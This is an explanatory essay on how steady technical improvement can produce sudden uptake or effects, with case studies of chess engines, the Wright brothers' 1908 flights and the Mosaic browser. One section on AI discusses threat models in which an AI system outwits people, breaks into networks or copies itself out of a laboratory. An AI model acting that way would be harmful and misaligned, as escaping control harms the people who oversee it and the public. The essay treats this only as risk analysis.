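# Product Launches That Suddenly Popularized Gradually Developed Technologies

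## What it means for progress to be gradual and its effects sudden

Some technologies improve for years with little public notice and then spread fast after a single launch or demonstration. The usual examples are the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the Mosaic web browser, the iPhone and ChatGPT. People conclude from these examples that a technology can improve steadily while its use, or its effect on everyone else, jumps. The claim is plausible, but testing it requires distinguishing between better machines, more buyers and a changed economy, all of which people ordinarily call "progress".

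### Three curves

Capability is what the best existing version of a technology can do, whether or not the public can use it. Uptake is the number of people or firms that use the technology. Wider effects are the changes in output, jobs, prices, security or policy that result from its use. Each can be plotted as a curve over time, and the shape of one curve does not determine the shape of the next.

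Suppose dictation software gets 20 words in every 100 wrong at first, and one word fewer each year. A user's adoption threshold is the level of performance at which they start to find a product worth having. Of the 1,000 law offices that might buy the software, 50 would accept eight errors per 100 words, 850 need five or fewer, and the last 100 need two or fewer. In year 14 the software makes six errors and has 50 customers. In year 15 it makes five errors and has 900. Use has risen eighteenfold in a year when the software improved by the same amount as in every previous year. The offices keep their typists until the typists retire, so typing jobs decline gradually over another two decades.

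The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years, in connection with AI, about whether progress is "lumpy". *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence about how AI might develop, explains that lumpy progress comes in large chunks rather than a slower, steadier stream. Hanson reads the literature as showing that most innovation consists of many little things, with a bigger one once in a while. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, separates the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, which concerns whether one large system does a wide range of work or many narrow services divide it between them. The lumpiness of uptake is different from both. Someone could accept Hanson's view of innovation and still expect use to grow suddenly, since the dictation software involves no big innovation.

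### Why a smooth trend may give little warning

*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this distinction to AI. It argues that an AI system can quickly become able to outwit us even while its intelligence increases slowly. This matters because people often take comfort from smooth trends, and the post is a reply to the idea that society will see dangerous abilities coming if AI improves gradually.

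Chess is the post's neatest illustration, borrowed from Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic. Chess engines gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts the result. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer; ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. The standard Elo formula shows where the suddenness comes from. If the engine's rating exceeds the human's by $d$ points, its expected score is

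$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

When the engine trails by 600 points, a year's gain of 50 lifts its expected score from about 3% to 4%, which nobody would notice. When the two are level, the same 50 points lift it from 50% to 57%. A straight line goes in and an S-shaped curve comes out. (The round numbers in the story don't quite fit together, though. At 50 points a year the passage from 10% to 90% takes about fifteen years, and ten years only gets the engine from 19% to 81%.)

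The post's other historical case, the replacement of horses by engines, is weaker. In its account, engines improved for two centuries, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The improvement was indeed gradual. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) gives the thermal efficiency of steam engines as 0.5% around 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% by 1900. But the machines that replaced horses in the 1930s mostly burned petrol, so the account treats two technologies as one, and a twenty-year decline is sudden only in comparison with two centuries of improvement.

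A smooth trend gives more warning of a sudden effect when people know where the threshold lies. Human chess players had ratings on the same scale as chess programs, so an observer could have plotted both and predicted when the programs would overtake them. There is no comparable rating for the ability to outwit a government or run a research laboratory without people. Someone who can extrapolate an AI system's test scores quite well may therefore not know what score would indicate that it can do either.

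Others expect AI's effects to lag behind its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, the applications people build from them, and adoption each move on their own timescale, and that transformative effects will take decades. *AGI is not a milestone*, a similar essay, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. It argues that even if a system crosses some agreed threshold, industries will need many complementary inventions before it makes them more productive, and those inventions spread only as fast as people and institutions can adopt them.

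The two camps are partly talking about different ways AI could have effects. For AI to raise productivity, thousands of firms must buy it and reorganize around it. A system that can break into networks or copy itself out of a laboratory might do harm with only one or very few users. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect slow economic effects, but a much weaker reason to expect slow effects on security. It also doesn't settle the separate dispute over AI takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it.

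### Counting a jump in years

To say that capability grew smoothly, one needs some measure of what a jump would have looked like. The most systematic attempt is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group went on updating until 2020. Its researchers measure a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once:

$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since last value}$$

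AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that is at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new version reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large.

Deciding what the past rate of progress was can be difficult, and the choice can greatly change how sudden a jump appears. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes treating a trend as either linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and choosing by eye which stretch of history counts as the current trend. The SS Great Eastern, an 1850s steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warship sizes had been growing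 faster than exponentially, and against a curve that allows for this, the same ship was only 11 to 13 years early. A researcher therefore also judged whether each jump was a clear break from a well-formed trend, and the group calls those that passed "robust".

AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen contained one of more than a hundred. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

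- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor that worked at unusually warm temperatures

On average, jumps of this kind accounted for about 14% of the total progress in a trend.

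A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it broke sharply from the earlier trend. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of trend. Neither of the two AI cases showed a jump that large either. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 victory in an image-labelling contest is a landmark of modern AI, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was itself just two years long. The rating of the best chess program showed no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018, and Grace found the record so smooth that a point four years ahead stands out. Computers went from losing to winning at chess within about a decade, even though chess is one of the smoothest capability trends in the collection, so it clearly illustrates how gradual progress can have sudden effects.

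The Atlantic flight is a similar case. Aeroplanes got faster fairly steadily, and airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. But an aeroplane could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until it had a range of about 1,600 miles. When two British airmen made the crossing in 1919, sixteen years of improvement in speed therefore entered the Atlantic record at once. They crossed about four times faster than the best liners, and AI Impacts puts the jump in the speed of carrying a military payload at 351 years. Grace estimates that if the Wrights' first machine had had the range in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships.

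She also thinks that someone following rocket speeds could have forecast the missile's jump. An unpowered projectile has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and rocket speeds were visibly climbing towards that figure. Someone who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic would not have expected the jump.

Thresholds of this kind need not make everything jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers boats that improve smoothly until one day they can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if a gun that fires at 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times more than a slower one, makers will spend up to nearly a hundred times more to build it. The buyer then gets a far better gun at a far higher price, so speed jumps but value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical and has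 little evidence behind it. The main evidence is that nuclear weapons made about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy per unit of weight, without clearly being a cheaper way to blow things up. The example also shows a limit of the argument, because a bomb can transform world politics without being good value.

### What the count leaves out

The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so their figures are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in general. Much of the data is patchy, and Grace expects more work to turn up many small errors. Thirty of the 38 measures describe a product or a physical quantity, such as the span of a bridge or the brightness of a lamp, so the tally is mostly evidence about capability and includes very little about how fast people adopted the technologies.

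The choice of measure also matters. For short messages, the telegraph cable of 1858 was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But it needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts suggests that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible, and that an apparent leap often looks smaller once quick but obscure earlier progress is counted. One commenter on the post objects that historians can make any history look smooth or abrupt by choosing the measure and the years. The objection is fair, and the best protection is to choose a measure that people cared about at the time and stick to it.

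AI Impacts deliberately excludes first steps from zero, which is the most important omission for launches. In the group's own example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress by the formula but is uninformative. AI Impacts also excludes any point with fewer than two earlier points. These exclusions are sensible, but a launch is very often a first step from zero in the number of users, and the method can't measure such a step.

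### Growth from a tiny base

Percentages have a milder form of the same problem. Treese, in *20 more fascinating facts from the Internet Index*, put the annual growth of World Wide Web traffic at 341,634%, against 997% for Gopher, a rival system in which users found documents through menus. The University of Chicago's short timeline, *World Wide Web*, dates both figures to 1993. But in June of that year the web's inventor, Berners-Lee (1993), in *Latest NSFnet trends*, counted only about 75 registered web hosts. *PS chart*, a note from about the same time on traffic over the main American backbone, shows Gopher still carrying more traffic than the web, but only about an eighteenth as much as plain file transfer.

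The web's growth of 341,634% means its traffic multiplied by about 3,400, while Gopher's 997% means its traffic multiplied by 11. If Gopher had begun the year with a million packets of data and the web with a thousand, Gopher would have ended with 11 million and the web with 3.4 million, so the web would still have been behind and would have gained less. By September 1994 the web was third among all services on the backbone by volume of data, and Sanders (1994), in *WWW packet count info and history*, found it doubling about every four months, or growing 700% a year. Its growth rate was much lower by the time it had become important, so a growth rate means little without knowing what share of possible users the technology has reached.

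### Four questions for any launch

A launch is a public release or demonstration that lets outsiders see or use a capability. It can fall before, during or long after the steep part of any of the curves, and a famous date settles very little by itself. Four questions separate what happened in a given case:

- How did the capability grow before the launch, and did the launched version break from that trend?
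- What did the launch add? It might be better performance, but it might also be a lower price, an easier way in, or simply proof for people who had not believed the reports.
- How fast did use rise afterwards, in absolute numbers and as a share of those who could have used it?
- How soon did wider effects follow, and did they have to wait for mass use, or were a few users enough?

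## The Wright brothers' public flights of 1908

Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. By October 1905 their aeroplane could stay up for more than half an hour and turn whenever the pilot wanted. Then they put it away, and the public did not see it fly until August 1908. For almost three years the best aeroplane in the world existed and few people believed in it, which makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of the launch from the capabilities of the technology.

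### From 59 seconds to 39 minutes

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. Wilbur made the fourth and last flight of the day, covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. Soon afterwards, a gust wrecked the machine. Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* calls it possibly the worst aeroplane ever to fly.

The brothers spent the next two years making flight practical at Huffman Prairie, a pasture eight miles outside Dayton. Renstrom (2003), in *Wilbur & Orville Wright*, a chronology he compiled largely from their own papers, counts 105 starts in 1904 that added up to only 49 minutes in the air. Wilbur made his first turn that September and his first complete circle five days later. The longest flight of each season shows how quickly they improved:

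| Season | Time in the air | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 59 seconds | 852 feet |
| 1904 | 5 minutes 4 seconds | 2¾ miles |
| 1905 | 39 minutes 24 seconds | 24 miles |
| 1906 and 1907 | no flights | none |
| 1908 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 77 miles |

Accounts differ on how long the 1905 machine could stay in the air. Smithsonian magazine's *1908*, by the Wright biographer Tom Crouch, says it could fly for more than an hour at a time. But Renstrom took his figures for that year from Wilbur's diary, which is better evidence. The longest 1905 flight in the diary, on 5 October, lasted 39 minutes and 24 seconds. Neither brother flew for an hour until September 1908.

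The duration of the Wrights' longest flight grew fivefold from 1903 to 1904, nearly eightfold from 1904 to 1905, and less than fourfold from 1905 to the end of 1908. The fastest improvement therefore came when almost nobody was watching. Renstrom counts 17 witnesses to the flights of 1905. The first eyewitness report of a powered flight had appeared in January 1905 in *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, whose editor had driven nearly 200 miles to see Wilbur fly his first circle.

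### Two and a half years on the ground

The Wrights did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908. The usual explanation, which Crouch also gives, is that they feared imitators and would not show the machine without a patent and a signed sales contract. The patent explains only part of the delay, since the United States Patent Office granted it in May 1906, when the brothers still had no buyer.

The Wright brothers were willing to let a customer reject the machine after a trial flight, but they wanted the customer to sign a contract first. Customers wanted to see a flight before signing. The American army's procurement board asked for drawings in October 1905, did not get a satisfactory answer and dropped the matter. The British War Office wanted its attaché to see a flight. A French syndicate took an option at a million francs, about $200,000, but let it lapse in April 1906 when the two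 sides could not agree on changes. In November the brothers announced that they would not fly in public because it might spoil the negotiations. Wilbur explained their reasoning in a letter of December 1907: "We do not fear any serious competition until after we show our machine."

Oddly, the Wrights' secrecy hid their flying much better than their design. Anyone in France could have learned how they controlled their machine from their French patent, which had been in print since September 1904 and was republished by the Paris journal *L'Aérophile* in January 1906. Reports of the flights were also available. In November 1905 the sports paper *L'Auto* published a letter from the brothers that caused a sensation, and an American balloonist in Paris asked his brother-in-law in Ohio to investigate. The brother-in-law questioned witnesses in Dayton and cabled back that the claims were fully verified.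 *Scientific American* sent a questionnaire to 17 witnesses and published the results in April 1906.

Many people in France still did not believe that the Wrights had flown. Simanaitis, in *THE FERVOR OF FRENCH FLYERS, 1898*, describes the aviation pioneer Victor Tatin complaining in 1904 that the reports from Kitty Hawk were incomplete and contradictory, and resenting the idea that Americans might complete a French invention. French newspapers called the brothers *bluffeurs*. Parks (2011), in *Fliers or liars?*, quotes the *New York Herald*'s Paris edition of February 1906: "They are in fact either fliers or liars." National pride contributed to the doubt, but the doubt was also understandable, because two unknown men were asking a million francs for a machine that they refused to show, while crowds could by then watch other people try to fly.

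### What the rivals could do

On 23 October 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 197 feet before a large crowd, never more than 15 feet up. The flight was very short by the Wrights' standards, but his machine took off under its own power, as European competitions required, while the Wrights had used a catapult since September 1904. Frenchmen who regarded Santos-Dumont as the first real flier had seen him fly but had not seen the Wrights.

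Other aviators followed. On 13 January 1908 Henry Farman flew a one-kilometre circle near Paris in a machine built by the Voisin firm and won 50,000 francs. In America the inventor Alexander Graham Bell had founded the Aerial Experiment Association, a small group that included the engine maker Glenn Curtiss and an army lieutenant, Thomas Selfridge. On 4 July 1908 Curtiss flew the group's aeroplane, the *June Bug*, almost a mile in 1 minute 42.5 seconds.

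The Americans had been in contact with the Wrights, however. Curtiss had visited the brothers in September 1906, seen photographs of their flights and discussed the machine with them at length. Selfridge wrote to them for technical data in January 1908, and they sent it. When Orville heard that the *June Bug* used ailerons, hinged surfaces that roll an aeroplane to one side, he wrote to Curtiss that the ailerons infringed the Wrights' patents.

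### Le Mans and Fort Myer

Early in 1908 the brothers finally got their contracts. In February the American army agreed to pay $25,000 for a machine that met its specification, and in March a French syndicate led by the businessman Lazare Weiller agreed to form a company once Wilbur had made two qualifying flights. After practicing at Kitty Hawk, where they carried a passenger for the first time, Wilbur went to France and Orville prepared for the army's trials at Fort Myer, near Washington.

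Wilbur made his first public flight on 8 August 1908, at a racecourse outside Le Mans. It lasted 1 minute 45 seconds, less than three seconds longer than Curtiss's flight of the month before. His estimated speed was 55 kilometres an hour (about 34 mph), a little slower than the 38 mph the brothers had averaged on their long flight of 1905. *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation*, a paper more sympathetic to Santos-Dumont, describes the results that August as disappointing, which is fair if they are judged only by time and speed, and its abstract dates the impressive flights to later in the year.

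The fliers in the crowd were looking at the turns. An aeroplane turns well only if it banks, that is, tilts towards the inside of the curve, so that part of the wings' lift pulls it round. For a level turn at speed $v$ and bank angle $\phi$, with $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, the radius is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

At 38 miles an hour, an aircraft banked at 5 degrees turns in a circle of about 340 metres' radius, while one banked at 20 degrees turns in a circle of about 80 metres' radius. Farman's machine had no proper means of rolling, so he had to turn it with the rudder in a wide, nearly flat curve. Wilbur could twist his wings to raise one side and lower the other, and use the rudder to keep the nose from swinging the wrong way. This let him bank into a tight turn, hold it and level out again. *Aeronautics, 1898-1909* states that nobody else at the time had a practical aircraft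 that a pilot could fully control and manoeuvre at will.

French fliers understood this at once. Léon Delagrange said "we are beaten", and Louis Blériot said that Wilbur had them all in his hands. Ernest Archdeacon, who had been the foremost doubter, wrote in *L'Auto* that Europe had accused the brothers of bluff for too long. In principle, they could already have learned the method from the French patent, but the demonstration proved that it worked and let them see someone using it.

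Later flights lasted longer. At Fort Myer, Orville flew for an hour and two minutes on 9 September, circling the field 55 times, and stayed up for an hour and a quarter three days later. On 17 September a propeller blade broke while he was carrying Selfridge as a passenger, and the machine fell about 75 feet. Selfridge died, the first person killed in a powered aeroplane, and Orville was severely injured. The army ended its trials for the year, but the accident did not discredit the machine for long. Four days later Wilbur set a world endurance record of an hour and a half in France. On 10 October he flew 55 kilometres with the mathematician Paul Painlevé as a passenger, which satisfied the French contract. On 31 December he flew for 2 hours and 20 minutes and won the Michelin Cup for the longest flight of the year.

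Parks counts about 60 passengers and nine world records around Le Mans, and 286 flights by the brothers in Europe by October 1909. Wilbur also trained three French pilots, which showed buyers that other people could learn to fly the aeroplane. In October 1909 he flew up the Hudson River and back during a public celebration, and perhaps a million New Yorkers saw an aeroplane fly for the first time, according to the National Archives' *The First Aeroplane Take Off from a Ship, November 14, 1910* (2020).

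### The rush into aviation

The best counts of what followed come from the economist Peter Meyer, who has been assembling early aeronautical patents and publications from around the world. In *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (2025), he found that aeronautical patents grew by 5 to 7% a year until about 1906, roughly as fast as patents in general. Annual applications then more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910, an increase that would have taken 20 to 28 years at the old rate.

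He marks the work as preliminary, and patents are an imperfect measure of activity. About 40% of those in his collection are additions to earlier patents or copies filed in another country. But that share was about the same before the boom as during it, so they do not explain the rise. His count of newcomers, people who first filed a patent or appeared in the aeronautical literature in a given year, also shot up in 1907 and stayed high until 1910. Most of those who arrived from 1908 to 1910 seem to have filed one design, perhaps in several countries, and given up.

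Meyer describes a wave of new aeroplane makers across the industrial countries in 1908, followed by dozens of exhibitions and hundreds of local flying clubs. The three Short brothers founded the first British aircraft manufacturer that year. After two unsuccessful designs of their own, they took a licence in February 1909 to build six Wright machines, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Earliest Overseas Aviation Companies*. A French Wright company had begun in November 1908, and the Wrights' American company followed in 1909 with a capital of $1 million, according to *Airplane Business Intro*. Founding dates need some care, because WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation* dates Gabriel Voisin's company to 1910, two years after Farman won his prize in a Voisin.

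These numbers represent very rapid growth but very low uptake. An order for six aeroplanes was a serious one. When France's Aéro-Club issued the brothers pilots' licences in January 1909, Orville's was number 14 and Wilbur's number 15. Aviation caught on far faster as a spectacle than as a means of transport. At Pau, in the south of France, as many as 10,000 people sometimes came to watch Wilbur fly.

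By the summer of 1909, other aviators were making the most famous flights. Blériot crossed the English Channel on 25 July in a monoplane of his own design. Neither Wright brother attended the first great international flying meeting, held at Reims a month later. Curtiss won the main speed prize there and Farman won the distance prize, both in machines whose layout came from someone other than the Wrights.

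### How much the demonstrations caused

The aviation boom began before Wilbur Wright flew at Le Mans in August 1908. Patents and publications had begun to rise sharply by 1907, and many new people were already entering the field. In Meyer's data, the move from balloons to fixed wings was sharpest between 1903 and 1905, before most of the world knew of the Wrights' success. *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* credits the boom to Santos-Dumont, whose friends set up aeroplane factories after his flights of 1906, and this explanation fits the timing better than Le Mans does.

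Some of the European progress "already under way" in 1908, though, was probably a delayed response to work the Wrights had done in private but allowed others to hear about. The engineer Octave Chanute had described their gliders to the Aéro-Club in Paris in April 1903 and then published scale drawings, and Renstrom credits him with reviving European interest in aviation. The sensational letter in *L'Auto* came out just before the upturn in patents.

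The evidence is stronger that the demonstrations changed what people built and bought. The French contract made payment depend on them. The Shorts, whose own designs had failed, bought a licence for one they knew worked. The testimony of Blériot and Delagrange is also strong evidence, because they had good reason to play down a foreign rival. But the *June Bug* had ailerons before Wilbur flew at Le Mans, and Farman could already fly a circle, if clumsily. Europeans would probably have worked out proper control within a few years without the demonstrations, but the flights at Le Mans helped them get there sooner and showed investors which approach to back.

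It is unclear how much of the growth in 1909 and 1910 resulted from the Wrights' flights at Le Mans. Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, connects the start of the industry with the public exhibitions of 1908, but Farman's circle and the *June Bug* also date from that year, and annual figures cannot separate the effects of Farman's flight in January from those of the Wrights' in August. Meyer expects that his patent data will eventually support monthly counts. A noticeably faster rise in filings from the autumn of 1908 would greatly strengthen the case that the Le Mans flights drove the growth. If filings instead followed the trend that began in 1906 or 1907, the flights mainly affected who led the industry and which designs it used.

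### Speed, war and passengers

Aeroplanes did not suddenly get faster in 1908. Airspeed records rose by an average of about 16 miles an hour each year until they jumped in 1956, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. The data come from a Wikipedia list that the researchers did not verify. A bigger limitation is that control, not speed, impressed people at Le Mans. No comparable record exists of how well pilots could turn. A chart of control might well show a jump in 1905, when the Wrights mastered it, or in 1908 if it included only public flights.

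Useful transport took much longer. Two weeks after the first flight in 1903, a Boston businessman named Godfrey Cabot wrote to the brothers asking whether their machine could carry a 100-pound sack of carbon black, a sooty pigment, 16 miles from his mine in West Virginia to the nearest railway. Its best flight at the time was 852 feet. By October 1908 Wilbur could carry a grown man twice the distance Cabot needed, but the army was paying $25,000 for one machine, which was far too expensive for hauling carbon black.

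Meyer finds that around 1911 passenger traffic was minimal and military and postal contracts were small. Most of the money came from exhibitions, and interest in those seems to have peaked in 1910. The First World War gave the industry its first substantial revenues, from governments, and companies' share of aeronautical patents rose from about a tenth to about a quarter. The aeroplane that made the Atlantic crossing of 1919 was a wartime bomber. Pan American began regular passenger flights across the ocean in 1939, nearly 31 years after Le Mans.

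## The Mosaic web browser, 1993

Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina wrote Mosaic, a program for viewing the World Wide Web, at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). People often credit it with turning the web from a physicists' tool into a mass medium. The web's inventor had spent the two years before Mosaic trying to get people to use his invention, so counts of the web's size exist from both before and after the launch. These counts can be used to check whether Mosaic changed how fast the web grew.

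### The web before Mosaic

By 1993 the internet was more than twenty years old. It had an estimated 15 million users, according to a November 1993 press report in History of Information's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet in 1993*. The largest part of its traffic was FTP (File Transfer Protocol), which copies files between computers. Gopher, a menu-based system from the University of Minnesota, made things easier to find.

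Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A link on a web page can lead to any document on the network. Earlier systems of linked text, or hypertext, usually kept their links in a database so that none could break. Berners-Lee (1996), in *The World Wide Web*, calls giving up that guarantee his main compromise. The compromise let anyone link to a page without asking its owner, which allowed the web to grow very large. Web browsers could also read Gopher and FTP files, so newcomers didn't have to abandon what they already used.

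The first browser, finished at the end of 1990, had a point-and-click display, but it ran only on NeXT computers, which few people owned. Nicola Pellow, a student at CERN, wrote a simpler text browser that worked on almost any machine. Others then built graphical browsers for Unix, the operating system of most scientific workstations. Students at Helsinki University of Technology made Erwise, and the Berkeley student Pei Wei made Viola (or ViolaWWW). Fischetti's *Facts about the Web's Creation* dates Erwise to April 1992 and Viola to May. Robert Cailliau of CERN started a Macintosh browser that summer.

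### What Mosaic added

A colleague introduced NCSA's developers to the web in mid-1992, according to UC Irvine's *History of the Web Development Community*. Andreessen announced Mosaic in January 1993. The first test version, for Unix, came out in February, according to W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*.

Mosaic's best-known feature was embedded images, which appeared on the same page as the text. Berners-Lee seems to have admired the browser but not considered it a turning point. Web Development History reproduces his messages to Andreessen, in which he praised practical features such as printing and bookmarks and remarked, "Every new browser is sexier than the last."

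Ease of use probably mattered more than any single feature. CERN's *1990: Tim Berners-Lee invents the Web* stresses that Mosaic was easy to install and run on ordinary PCs and Macintoshes. For its first seven months, however, Mosaic was mainly for people with Unix workstations. W3C dates working versions for PCs and Macintoshes to September 1993, and Wikipedia's *Mosaic (web browser)* dates version 1.0 for Windows to 11 November.

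Mosaic made a good browser available to many more people, but it did little to extend what the best browser could do. Hypertext, the web, the graphical browser and even the Macintosh browser all existed before it. Berners-Lee's original program was better in one way, because it could edit pages as well as display them. Berners-Lee (1998), in the one-page memoir *The World Wide Web*, was still complaining that very few people had good tools for writing hypertext.

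### Counting the early web

Berners-Lee kept a list of known web servers, the computers that hold pages and send them out, and relied on owners to register them. The list grew from about 75 servers in mid-June 1993 to 100 on 1 July, when Berners-Lee (1993), in *Attention Server Administrators*, asked anyone missing from it to write in. Matthew Gray instead searched for sites with a program called the Wanderer, which found more than the list included. *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) also gives shares of traffic on NSFNET, the main American backbone, until it closed in April 1995.

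| Month | Servers on the CERN list or known to CERN | Sites counted by Gray | Web's share of backbone traffic | Gopher's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1992 | 26 | | | |
| Jan 1993 | about 50 | | | |
| June 1993 | about 75 | 130 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Oct 1993 | over 200 | | | |
| Dec 1993 | | 623 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| June 1994 | over 1,500 | 2,738 | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| Dec 1994 | | 10,022 | 16.0% | 3.6% |
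| Mar 1995 | | | 23.9% | 2.5% |
| June 1995 | | 23,500 | | |
| Jan 1996 | | 100,000 | | |
| June 1996 | | 230,000 (estimate) | | |

The first column comes from W3C, except for Berners-Lee's June 1993 figure.

The traffic chart that put the web behind Gopher and FTP in June 1993, *PS chart*, came from Richard Wiggins, who ran Michigan State University's Gopher service. FTP had 22% of the backbone's packets, the small units in which networks send data. Gopher ranked eleventh among all services and the web twenty-first, with 0.276%. Wiggins counted packets because they reflect user activity more closely than bytes, whose total can be inflated by one huge file. When an earlier version of the chart circulated, Andreessen replied to Berners-Lee that bytes might be fairer. Gray's shares appear to count bytes and are slightly more favourable to the web, but Gopher leads on both measures until the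 first half of 1994.

Neither measure captures everything people did with Mosaic. The backbone's statistics counted Gopher documents read in Mosaic as Gopher traffic, and they left out traffic within Europe, where the web began.

By then, NCSA's own server was struggling. According to the November press report, its load rose from almost 100,000 requests a day in June to almost 400,000 in October, and officials said they might have to turn a $15 million supercomputer into a full-time electronic librarian. It is doubtful that these figures were daily, since another account from the period gives roughly 100,000 requests a week for July, but the load would have quadrupled in four months with either unit.

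### The 341,634% figure

Treese's growth figure mostly reflects how small the web was to begin with. The University of Chicago's timeline makes it look like a measure of Mosaic's effect by listing it directly after "Mosaic released".

A rough calculation shows how tiny that was. The backbone carried 45.7 billion packets in December 1993, according to the monthly totals in NANOG (1995), an archive of the North American network operators' group. At Gray's 2.2%, about a billion of those belonged to the web. If traffic had multiplied by about 3,400 over the year, the web had only some 300,000 packets in December 1992, or one in every 75,000. At the average packet size of 1994, that is about 75 megabytes for the whole month, roughly an eighth of what fits on a compact disc. (The calculation applies a share of bytes to a count of packets, so it gives only the order of magnitude.)

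Web traffic was still so low that a few enthusiasts or a single machine could produce enormous percentage increases. In *Re: usage stats*, an exchange among web developers in the spring of 1993, one writer reported that web use had risen 2,800% between December and March, compared with 65% for Gopher. Another had been pleased by the growth on his own server until he found in its log that a robot at NCSA had raised his load from about 20 requests a day to more than 1,000. Someone suggested in reply that he yell at Eric Bina, Mosaic's co-author, who had been working on automated tools for scanning the network.

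### Looking for a bend in the curve

Bob Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet networking, gave the popular account in a 1995 column that Net Valley reproduces. He wrote that a few people noticed the web in its first generation, and that several million "suddenly noticed" it after Mosaic came out.

Checking this means separating Mosaic's effect from growth that would have happened anyway. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor each year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a launch can shift that line upwards, make it steeper, or do neither:

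$$\log_{10} N(t) = a + bt + c\,D(t) + d\,(t - t_0)\,D(t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests or servers, $t$ is time in years, $t_0$ is the launch date, and $D$ is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. The growth rate before the launch is $b$, so $b = 1$ means tenfold growth each year. The coefficient $c$ measures a one-off jump, and $d$ measures a lasting change in the growth rate. If Mosaic made no difference, both are about zero.

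The longest record is the load on CERN's first web server, info.cern.ch. Fischetti reports 100 page views a day in August 1991, 1,000 in August 1992 and 10,000 in August 1993. W3C's chronology lists the load in June 1994 as 1,000 times its level three years earlier. Berners-Lee's 1996 essay describes steady exponential growth of tenfold a year for three years, in which "one could not put a finger on any particular date". In this series $b$ is 1, and $c$ and $d$ are close to zero.

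Growth of this kind can feel sudden even without a break in the trend. CERN's *A short history of the Web* reports 10 million web users at the end of 1994. If the number of users had also grown tenfold a year, there would have been a million a year earlier. Nine in ten users would have arrived during 1994, and most would have thought that the web had just taken off. People who watched the numbers closely also had trouble keeping up. *A Scalable HTTP Server*, by Katz, Butler and McGrath of NCSA's server staff, said that exponential growth was making it harder to anticipate how much capacity a site would need.

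But web use may have accelerated without the CERN series showing it. The load on one server equals total web use multiplied by that server's share of it. In 1991 almost everyone on the web had a reason to visit CERN's server. By late 1993 Mosaic's users had an obvious alternative in NCSA's site, which offered help with the program and announcements of new sites. If CERN's share was falling while total use accelerated, the load on its server could have stayed on a straight line.

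Growth in the number of web servers did speed up in mid-1993. CERN's list grew from 26 servers in early November 1992 to about 75 in mid-June 1993, a rate of five or six times a year. Over the next twelve months it grew twentyfold. That would have taken about 21 months at the earlier rate, so on this measure the web ended up about nine months ahead of its old trend. It was less than four months ahead of CERN's trend of tenfold growth a year. The early counts are small and not quite consistent (the 26 were the servers that CERN considered reasonably reliable), so even the nine-month figure is uncertain.

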